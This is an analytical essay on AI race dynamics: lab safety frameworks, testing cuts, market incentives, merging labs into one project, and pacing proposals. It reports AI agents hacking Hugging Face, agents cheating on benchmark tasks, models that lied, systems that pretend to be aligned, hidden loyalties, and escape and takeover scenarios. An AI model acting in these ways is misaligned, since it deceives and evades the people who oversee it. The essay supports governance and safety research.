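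Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it takes other companies' public models into account. Google reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

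This reasoning makes some sense for misuse but not for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for a model that provides it, so strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model has none. But if two labs each run a model with a 1 percent monthly chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2 percent a month, and the first model doesn't make the second any safer. Google compares its security with other companies' security, but it doesn't list their models among the factors for deploying a model that can automate AI research. OpenAI's clause applies to every risk category the company formally tracks, including AI that improves itself.

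Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Its internal safety group considers other companies' dangerous models and their safeguards whenever it judges whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared. Critics also objected that OpenAI had made tests for political disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it did so because many risks from persuasive AI need solutions across society.

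### Less testing, then a pause

The best-known evidence that a lab reduced its safety work is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before release, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI published its new risk framework shortly after such reports. The framework requires automated tests for every model it covers and adds slower expert studies when the safety group wants more evidence. Automation could save time without making the tests worse, but it can't replace an expert who needs weeks to find an unexpected problem.

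In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its model development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, its agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company paused some frontier training and added monitoring that increases compute use by about 20 percent. Anthropic saw no need to pause.

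If all of a lab's research took 20 percent more compute, the same chips could support only 83 percent as much of it. Under Gan's square-root rule, the lab's pace would fall by about 9 percent, so a year's progress would take about 13 months. Losing a month a year is a serious setback for a lab whose closest rivals are only weeks behind. Yet by mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Anthropic's best model, so OpenAI remained at the frontier despite the pause and the monitoring.

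OpenAI accepted this loss while its closest rival carried on, which a lab in a simple race model would not do. It had just had a very public failure, and its own framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

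OpenAI was changing those rules at the same time. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Waiting lets a company use what it has learned about the danger, but if it writes the rules when the model is nearly ready, it has a strong reason to choose rules that the model can pass.

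### What outsiders can check

Outsiders know little about how much labs devote to safety. Gan estimated from Anthropic's accounts that about 6 percent of the company's research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. Anthropic also dropped a plan for METR to check how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures.

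Even audited figures would depend on what counts as safety. In a hypothetical example from Larsen and Dean, a lab puts 64 percent of its compute into capability research and 4 percent into other research. If the lab relabelled capability research that used 6 percent of its compute, such as work on making agents follow instructions, its figure for other research would rise to 10 percent without any change in the work being done.

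Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In October 2026, METR reviewed the latest report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, the risk will rise as models become more capable unless the safeguards improve too.

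Anthropic requires an outside review whenever a report covers highly capable models and omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, can also request a public or private review at other times. In the required reviews, outside reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company, see an almost complete version of the report and publish their conclusions, including whether they think the omissions are reasonable. These rules let outsiders check Anthropic's reasoning, but they set no minimum for safety spending or testing time.

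In November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and describes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlined the company's safeguards from training to release, such as isolated test environments and monitoring of models it uses internally.

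### When safety wins customers

Competition can increase spending on safety if customers notice the added safety and pay for it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models one supplier of an AI model and several companies that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money and reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more safety training data.

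The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety. Each agency then negotiates a price for access, decides how much more to invest, and competes for customers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can win customers from the others. If the agencies coordinated to maximise the whole industry's profit, they would give no weight to customers who switched between them. Competing agencies want those customers, so they generally invest more than coordinated agencies would. In the race models, labs also want to take business from their rivals, but they do it by cutting safety.

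More competitors can still mean less safety at each company. Suppose the agencies' services are partly interchangeable (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then give the following results when the agencies do some safety training of their own:

| | 2 agencies | 5 agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data compared with the level that maximises industry profit | 15% more | 53% more |
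| Safety data per agency compared with two competing agencies | Same | 17% less |

With five agencies, each has a smaller business to protect, so it gains less from preventing accidents.

The supplier may invest too little because its work benefits every agency but it has to bargain for a share of the gains. Suppose the supplier has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and collects data that are only partly relevant to the agencies' work (0.5 in Tsoy's measure). If the agencies also invest, the supplier collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. It invests even less if it charges by the amount of text processed.

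Frontier labs are the suppliers in Tsoy's analysis, so the more encouraging result applies mainly to their business customers. The main model has only one supplier, but real labs compete, and a customer who can compare their AI systems may choose the safer one. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes and considers only smaller failures that more training data can reduce.

### Frequent failures and rare catastrophes

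Customers can already compare models on some kinds of misbehaviour. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. The results include:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
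| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI had the best result a few months after its own agents cheated by hacking Hugging Face. Embarrassment may have pushed it to fix the problem, although one set of tests can't show that. Google's two models also scored very differently, so a single score can't represent a company's approach to safety.

A customer who knows what to look for would probably catch Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating within two runs. But if a failure happens once in a million runs, a company that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day will wait almost three years on average to see it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. Testers can look for failures more efficiently, but they have to guess which situations might cause them. If the failure is an AI system that escapes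 and can't be stopped, customers won't get the chance to switch to a safer supplier.

Reputation has similar limits. A lab known for safety can attract customers and staff. Jacob Coxon, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. But a serious accident at one lab would hurt the reputation of the whole industry, including careful labs. Each lab therefore has less reason to prevent its own accidents than if it bore all the damage.

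Liability law makes companies pay for harm they cause, but only up to what they own. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the lab's expected loss is only $1 billion. If it considers only its own losses, it won't spend more than $1 billion to remove the risk. If the lab could pay for the accident in full, its expected loss would equal the expected damage.

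Insurers can add pressure on labs to be careful by charging careless ones more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. Insurance can also make a lab less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that insurers have the most to contribute on catastrophic risks, because customers and courts already discipline companies for many everyday accidents. He doubts that the right kind of insurance will develop unless governments require it, preferably through one specialised insurer that covers the few largest labs. Even then, no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed the economy it depended on.

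### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's founders hoped to get AI companies to compete on safety by showing "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei calls this competition a race to the top. A careful company without frontier models could still publish advice, but it would find it harder to show that its safeguards work on the most capable models, or that customers will accept them.

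There is some evidence that when one developer adopts a safety measure, others follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Some companies also began using filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic thinks its policy contributed to these changes, although the companies and governments may have had other reasons. In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI began its own programme two months later. But Amodei made the promise partly because of the Hugging Face incident, which gave OpenAI an even stronger reason to act.

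Companies can copy weaker rules as well as stronger ones. OpenAI introduced its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic made its own commitments depend on competitors. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic copied OpenAI, but the change is hard to describe as a race to the top.

Critics also object that Anthropic is speeding up the race it warns about. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". Thompson (2026) observes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that AI leaders publish warnings and then go back to building more powerful models. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company.

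In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitment Anthropic dropped in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. The signatories do not share a view of what Anthropic should do, since some want AI development to go faster and others want it to slow down.

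In Gan's model, a third racing lab raises the risk of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. As a rough estimate, a careful lab's influence would have to cut the industry's total hazard by about 45 percent to cancel this increase. The necessary reduction would be smaller if the lab were much safer than its rivals, or if another company would have taken its place. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on what its staff and investors would have done without it and how its chips would have been used, which nobody can observe.

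### Whether competition caused the cuts

A lab may reduce a safety measure because it is racing, because the measure didn't work, or because it has found something better. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against certain skilled insiders. That same month, the company first applied the standard's safeguards to a model. The timing suggests the company may have wanted to avoid a delay, but Anthropic said the dangers the standard covered did not justify protection against those insiders.

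Testing times are also hard to compare. A lab that releases one model a year and tests it for six months spends as much time testing as a lab that releases six models and tests each for one month. The second lab may catch problems earlier, because each model differs less from the last. But if every release is a large advance, testers have only a month to understand each one.

The share of spending that goes to safety can also mislead. If a lab's compute quadruples in a year while the share for safety falls from 10 to 5 percent, safety research still gets twice as much compute. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the danger grows. A company without rivals might also reduce the share for safety because it wanted to sell better models sooner.

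Companies' statements are only weak evidence of whether competition drove a decision. Blaming competitors gives an executive an excuse for an unpopular decision and an argument for regulation that would bind those competitors too. But a company that did cut testing to beat a rival would have good reason to say that its tests had become more efficient.

Researchers could learn more by comparing one lab's decisions over time. If the lab usually tested models for eight weeks but spent only three whenever a rival had just released a better one, competition would be a likely cause. Researchers would need to know when testing began, how many people took part, which problems the testers found and who approved the release. They would also have to check that the lab had not planned smaller updates for those dates.

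## One project or several

No single American company can use the country's lead over China to work on safety, because its American rivals would overtake it. Merging the labs into one project would remove that problem, and in Gan's model a lab with no rivals does go slowly. But the model assumes no foreign competitor, and it leaves out what the owner of the only frontier AI might do with that AI.

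In Forethought's 2024 comparison of one Western AGI project with several, updated in 2025, Davidson and Hadshar say they think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but that this is very uncertain. They define centralisation as merging all the projects, or closing all but the leading one, so that only one organisation does pretraining. This excludes rules that several labs must satisfy before they train a stronger model. They treat "Western" as meaning American because they expect no serious developers outside the United States and China.

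### Three ways to end up with one leader

| | How it comes about | Who controls it | Who is left to compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab that wins the race | Its lead grows until nobody can catch up | Its chief executive, board and shareholders, unless a government steps in | Labs that have fallen behind |
| A national project | A government merges the labs or closes all but one | That government, perhaps with a company | Foreign developers |
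| An international project | Several governments sign a treaty | Member governments, by vote | Countries that stay out |

Having several labs today does not guarantee several powerful labs later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the race could leave one project in charge. The project's board would decide which goals to give its AGI. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive lead, the board would in effect govern the world. A private company is the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. The more likely result is a government project set up in haste and without allies.

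Davidson and Hadshar think governments could stop any leader from getting so far ahead. They suggest, among other things, making the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grows about sixfold a year, a tenfold gap is about 15 months of progress, so the rule would hardly matter among American labs that are weeks apart. If an explosion brought a tenfold gain every month, the rule would keep rivals within about a month of the leader. But the government would have to enforce it against a company that was quickly becoming very hard to coerce.

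They also reject the common argument that centralisation is coming anyway. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both make money. Governments can also get closely involved through contracts and partnerships, as they do with arms makers.

### Racing at home

The best argument for a merger is that it removes the domestic race, while regulation can only restrain it. If a merged project found signs that a model was scheming (hiding its real goals), it could stop and study them without losing customers to a domestic rival. Anyone who wanted AI development to pause would have one organisation to persuade.

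Davidson and Hadshar expect a smaller benefit from a merger. Teams inside one project can race each other for compute and promotion. If regulation has already slowed the separate labs, a merger would add little. A merger would also remove the reasons rivals have to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products.

A commenter on their article replied that the labs had not raced to the top on safety in any way over the previous year. Later the commenter pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that people had used them anyway. One of the authors agreed that this was a small reason to expect less from customers, and had become more worried about racing for other reasons too. The author still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. The United States has at least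 four frontier labs, so a partial merger might be an improvement even if a complete one would not. (In Gan's model it would help only a little, since most of the benefit comes from removing the last rival.)

Labs can also cooperate without merging. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that in September 2026 the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. But rivals that agree to slow down can look like a cartel. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the companies' worries about antitrust law made many people suspect ulterior motives.

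### How China would respond

A merged American project would have more compute than any of its parts, so it could build a larger lead and use more of it for safety. How much larger depends on whether China merges its labs too. Suppose the United States has nine times as much compute as China, each country divides its compute equally among four labs that share nothing, and quadrupling a lab's compute doubles its pace. The table shows an American lab's pace as a multiple of a Chinese lab's.

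| | China keeps four labs | China merges its labs |
|---|---|---|
| The US keeps four labs | 3 | 1.5 |
| The US merges its labs | 6 | 3 |

If only the United States merges its projects, it goes from advancing 3 times as fast as China to 6 times as fast. If China merges too, the ratio returns to 3, but both countries advance twice as fast as before. Merging increases each country's pace relative to the other's, whatever the other does, so it can become part of the race.

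Davidson and Hadshar think China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up its own development and trying harder to steal American models. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A commenter objected that an AI system is equally worth stealing whoever built it. One of the authors replied that a merger would also signal that the United States was committing fully to AGI, which would give China more reason to believe that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate.

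This matters most if China is not racing yet. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to American sources. But China may be unable to speed up much because it has few advanced chips, a possibility Davidson and Hadshar list among the ways they could be wrong. In that case, a merger would widen the American lead and make a pause easier.

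A merger might also slow the United States down. Under the square-root rule, a merged project with four times the compute but half the skill in using it would go no faster than one lab does now. One commenter argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, debugging and which experiments to run, and that a single project would probably be worse managed than the best of several. Another cited fusion power, where government money went mainly to one type of reactor for about half a century and crowded out other designs. Others replied that fusion had lacked the technology it needed. For people who want more time for safety work, slower progress is a reason to merge. One author called that position reasonable but would rather not rely on bureaucracy to slow progress, because it slows safety work too.

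### Theft

Other things being equal, one project is easier to protect than several. It has fewer security systems that can fail, and it would probably have the government's best defences. With several projects, a thief can look for the weakest.

In one commenter's invented example, hackers have a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three projects and the hackers have to divide their effort, they might have a 33 percent chance against each. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance against each was about 21 percent.

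The single project's size could reverse this result. In Hadshar's example, a government replaces three labs of 100 staff each with one project of 1,000 to beat China. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak rises from 26 percent with the three labs to 63 percent with the single project. The government could also protect the labs without merging them. One author expects that it could give two to five projects enough security to stop most, and perhaps nearly all, attacks by the best state hackers.

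A merger would also make the weights a more valuable target, so attacks might start sooner, before the defences were ready. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would do more to keep models away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to attempt a harder theft and would have a stronger motive. Keeping models away from criminals and small states would still be a benefit if the models can help to make weapons.

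### How many chances of failure

Every project that builds a powerful AI system risks building a misaligned one. A commenter compared this to drawing balls from an urn where some balls are fatal, and argued for as few draws as possible.

If each of three projects has a 10 percent chance of building a misaligned system, all three avoid it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent, so there is a 27 percent chance that at least one fails. With five projects, the chance is 41 percent. These figures exclude the effect of racing, which would raise them. If competition raised the risk at each of three projects to 15 percent, the chance of at least one failure would be 39 percent.

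The multiplication is valid only if the risks are independent, and they aren't, because the labs have too much in common. They train similar models on similar data, and they learn methods from each other's papers and former staff. If a standard training method produces systems that only pretend to be aligned, it may do so at every lab that uses it. The table includes a case in which each project has a 10 percent risk of failure. In that case, there is a 5 percent chance of a shared flaw that ruins every project, and the rest of each project's risk is independent of the others'.

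| Chance that at least one project fails | 1 project | 3 projects | 5 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the risk is separate | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| Half of the risk is shared | 10% | 19% | 28% |
| All of the risk is shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The number of draws can also exceed the number of projects. One project that trains five generations of models takes five draws, although it can inspect each model before it trains the next.

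One author replied that "one good apple" might save the bunch. A responsible lab could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, prove that standard methods produce dangerous systems, or show that a careful company can still make money. If one aligned system were enough to protect everyone, a disaster would require every project to fail. If five independent projects each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. Shared flaws weaken this argument too. In the half-shared case, the chance that all five fail is still about 5 percent, because a shared flaw would make them all fail together.

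So the same five projects could mean a 41 percent risk or almost none, depending on whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe or one success is enough to prevent it. The commenter thinks attackers have the advantage, because people are easy to kill or blackmail and engineered diseases are easier to release than to stop. In the commenter's view, an aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would not help much. The commenter also doubts that a lab would give its rivals something as valuable as a solution to alignment.

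The author thought that good examples matter more now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. That suggests having several projects now and fewer later. Unfortunately, a later merger would also put the most power in one place.

### Who holds the power

Davidson and Hadshar object to a single project mainly because it would help a small group seize control of a country. Doing that today requires soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems could do much of their work. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a superintelligence that lets a country overpower its rivals would also let the few people who control it overpower their fellow citizens. They suggest that such a system would need principles that override its operators'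 instructions, just as people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

Those principles help only if nobody has secretly removed them. Davidson and Hadshar worry about secret loyalties, hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or some other small group. With several projects, rival labs have both the expertise to detect such a bias and a reason to announce it. A government that uses systems from three labs can also compare their answers. With one project, most of the people who could spot the problem work for the organisation that caused it. But a chief executive in a close race can more easily justify skipping the checks.

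A single project would also be closer to the government. A president has limited time, so if there were several labs, each would get less attention and keep more independence. If the labs merged, the state and the most capable AI would in practice be one centre of power.

Ordinary users might also lose access under a single project. Labs with rivals have to sell their best models soon and cheaply, while a single project could sell weaker ones at a high price and keep the best for itself. A commenter suggested that competition might instead discourage labs from selling at all. Suppose it costs $10 million to start selling a model, and a lone seller earns $100 million. If several equally good labs sell, the price falls to the cost of running the model and each lab loses its $10 million, so perhaps none would sell. This seems unlikely in practice, because the labs were almost equally good in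 late 2026 and all of them were selling.

Another commenter said that people could wait a few more years for the benefits of AI. The authors agreed, but they were worried about what people with advanced AI could do in the meantime to people without it.

The case for nationalisation starts from the same fear. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society can't leave in the hands of oligarchs. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), argues for expropriating the companies rather than rescuing them. *AGI and World Government* adds that company boards were not designed to govern political power, whereas democracies have long experience of it. This is a good argument against letting one company win the race, but it is weaker against several government-regulated companies, because then no company has the power Ackerman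 wants to take away.

Careful design could reduce the danger. Davidson and Hadshar describe a project that would do only pretraining, safety tests and the work these require. More than five private companies would then adapt its models and sell them. The project could not lobby, advertise or charge monopoly prices. This would end the domestic race to train larger models while keeping a market for their use. But the arrangement would depend on a law, which is easier to abolish than rival labs are, and Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project with that much power from ignoring the law.

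### When well-behaved systems compete

Dividing power among many projects does not necessarily keep people in control. Suppose every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, and two firms compete. One has its managers approve each important decision, while the other lets its AI act immediately, without approval. If the second firm wins customers because it is faster, the first has to stop asking its managers. After enough rounds of this, people still own the firms but no longer understand or direct what the firms do.

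Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument about states. Governments want AI that serves their own interests, and those that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. This could end in catastrophe even if the systems are aligned. An arms race would also leave commanders less time to decide, which could lead them to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

Merging developers would only partly reduce the pressure to remove people from decisions. A single project could still sell its AI to thousands of competing firms, which would face the same pressure, and armies would still compete with each other. A single developer could refuse to sell systems for some uses, but several developers could do the same under a common rule.

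### The case for a national project, and the trap

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known defence of an American push in 2024. He fears that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make a dictatorship permanent, and argued that the United States should compete hard because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the country could use part of its lead for alignment work when that mattered most, then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

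Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could produce an American dictator. They add that the plan works only if China doesn't attack first or refuse the terms, and if the US government cares about safety when the time comes. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. Several commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's article opposed a merger mainly because of who would run it.

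Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind such a race and argue that they are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, and governments know this, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project finished. China could also speed up its own work by stealing from the project, and preventing the theft would give it more reason to attack. An advantage that large also requires extremely fast progress, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. If the project succeeds anyway, the few people in charge of it can overpower their own country.

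Their argument depends on how each government sees the odds. In one of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. The United States therefore goes ahead, but it would wait if it thought the chance that China would build it was below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as the stag hunt discussed earlier. With their payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will too. The threshold in the earlier example was 44 percent, because losing to a rival was much worse there.

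Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would attack. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over what looks like harmless computing, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think the danger would rise sharply once an intelligence explosion was visible. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, the trap is less dangerous, but there is also less reason to race.

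*The Manhattan Trap* applies best to a project meant to beat China. A government could instead merge its labs to slow them down, which would give foreign rivals less to fear. One Forethought author thinks a merger for that purpose is much less likely, because talk of beating China is already common in Washington. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. If a government does centralise, the project's design would matter a great deal. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven such features for a project under direct US control.

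### An international project

A project that several governments control would have the advantages of a monopoly without giving that monopoly to one country. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries the chip industry depends on, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it could settle everyday questions alone and could never be outvoted. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when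 to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight.

The second requirement matters more than it looks. Companies could buy non-voting shares, up to 23 percent of the total. If they bought all of these, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, which is just over two thirds of the votes. The other founders' agreement would then be the only check left.

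To stop the United States from taking over, half of the data centres would be abroad, and the leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down. Each founder would also hold an encrypted piece of the model weights, and nobody could combine the pieces unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The United States might not accept shared off switches, so the plan includes an alternative in which each country owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

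Washington would have reasons to join anyway. Its allies would share the cost and secure its supply of chips, and they could threaten to withhold equipment it can't make itself. The plan would reduce the risk of dictatorship compared with a purely American project, but it would add bureaucracy and more places where secrets could leak. It would reduce racing compared with regulated private labs, but concentrate power. It would also speed up AI at first, because the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. The author would accept earlier AGI in return for more control over when to stop.

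Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat, the satellite organisation, as proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. But Intelsat lost its monopoly as it faced competition from national satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and it became a private company in 2001. For AGI, a monopoly of a few years might be enough if the dangerous period is short. Intelsat's members also shared all their technical information, which would be risky in an AGI project. A reply in the comments on the paper suggests sharing only some of it and requiring strong security from every member.

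China could join the project but would not be a founder. Countries that stayed out but agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the profits and access to some of the AI, while those that refused would lose all trade in AI. These terms could persuade China to stop, or leave it racing against a larger coalition. A co-author of the 2024 report thinks the case for merging American and Chinese development is stronger than the case for merging the American labs, because Washington can regulate its own companies but nobody can regulate both countries. However, he or she considers an agreement very unlikely. Commenters also expected spies to take what the project learned back to secret projects in their own countries. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for an international monopoly on atomic energy met similar obstacles in the 1940s, and they have more hope for joint safety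 research.

A narrower version might be easier to agree on. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and to encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Companies could keep most of their business, but it is unclear whether developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones. Footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* report that the Intelsat plan's author is now less sure that the world needs such a project at all, because a software-only intelligence explosion now seems likely to be milder and commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

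### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is about facts that later evidence could settle. People disagree about whether China would speed up, whether a government can secure several labs at once, whether regulation can restrain a domestic race, and whether one misaligned system could defeat many aligned ones. The most important disagreement may be about how likely an AI takeover is.

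Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a third and add 4 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the merger if they put the risk of takeover at 9 percent, because the merger would remove only 3 points of that risk. If they put it at 30 percent, they should support the merger, because it would remove 10 points. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misalignment below 10 percent and say that a much higher figure could change their conclusion.

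The choice depends on how bad each outcome would be, which evidence can't settle. If the person who estimates 9 percent thinks an AI takeover would be twice as bad as a dictatorship, removing 3 points of takeover risk is worth more than avoiding 4 points of dictatorship risk, and the merger becomes the better choice. One commenter would rather have almost any group of people in charge than lose control to AI. One author replied that it is not obvious which is worse, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

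Davidson and Hadshar think the number of projects matters less than how well governments manage them. Several badly regulated labs could waste time on useless rules and still cause a disaster, while a badly designed single project could be accountable to nobody. They prefer work that helps in both cases, such as better security and ways to detect secret loyalties, to campaigning for or against a merger.

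## Rules and agreements meant to slow the race

Labs could slow down together without merging if they all had to obey the same limit. No government has set such a limit, but several people who run labs now say they want one. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own proposal in two essays in September and November.

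### Amodei's three steps

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents sacrificed some of their own for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

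His first step is to give outside evaluators lasting access to each lab, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Evaluators let a lab's rivals find out whether it is keeping a promise to go slowly, though they don't slow it down themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that information can be enough to stop two firms from racing. The arrangement fails if a lab withholds the evidence that matters, and a lab that invites evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

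In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law prevents such an agreement. This would remove the main drawback of slowing down, because no lab would fall behind another by doing so. The third step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while keeping export controls on chips.

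### A waiting period for new models

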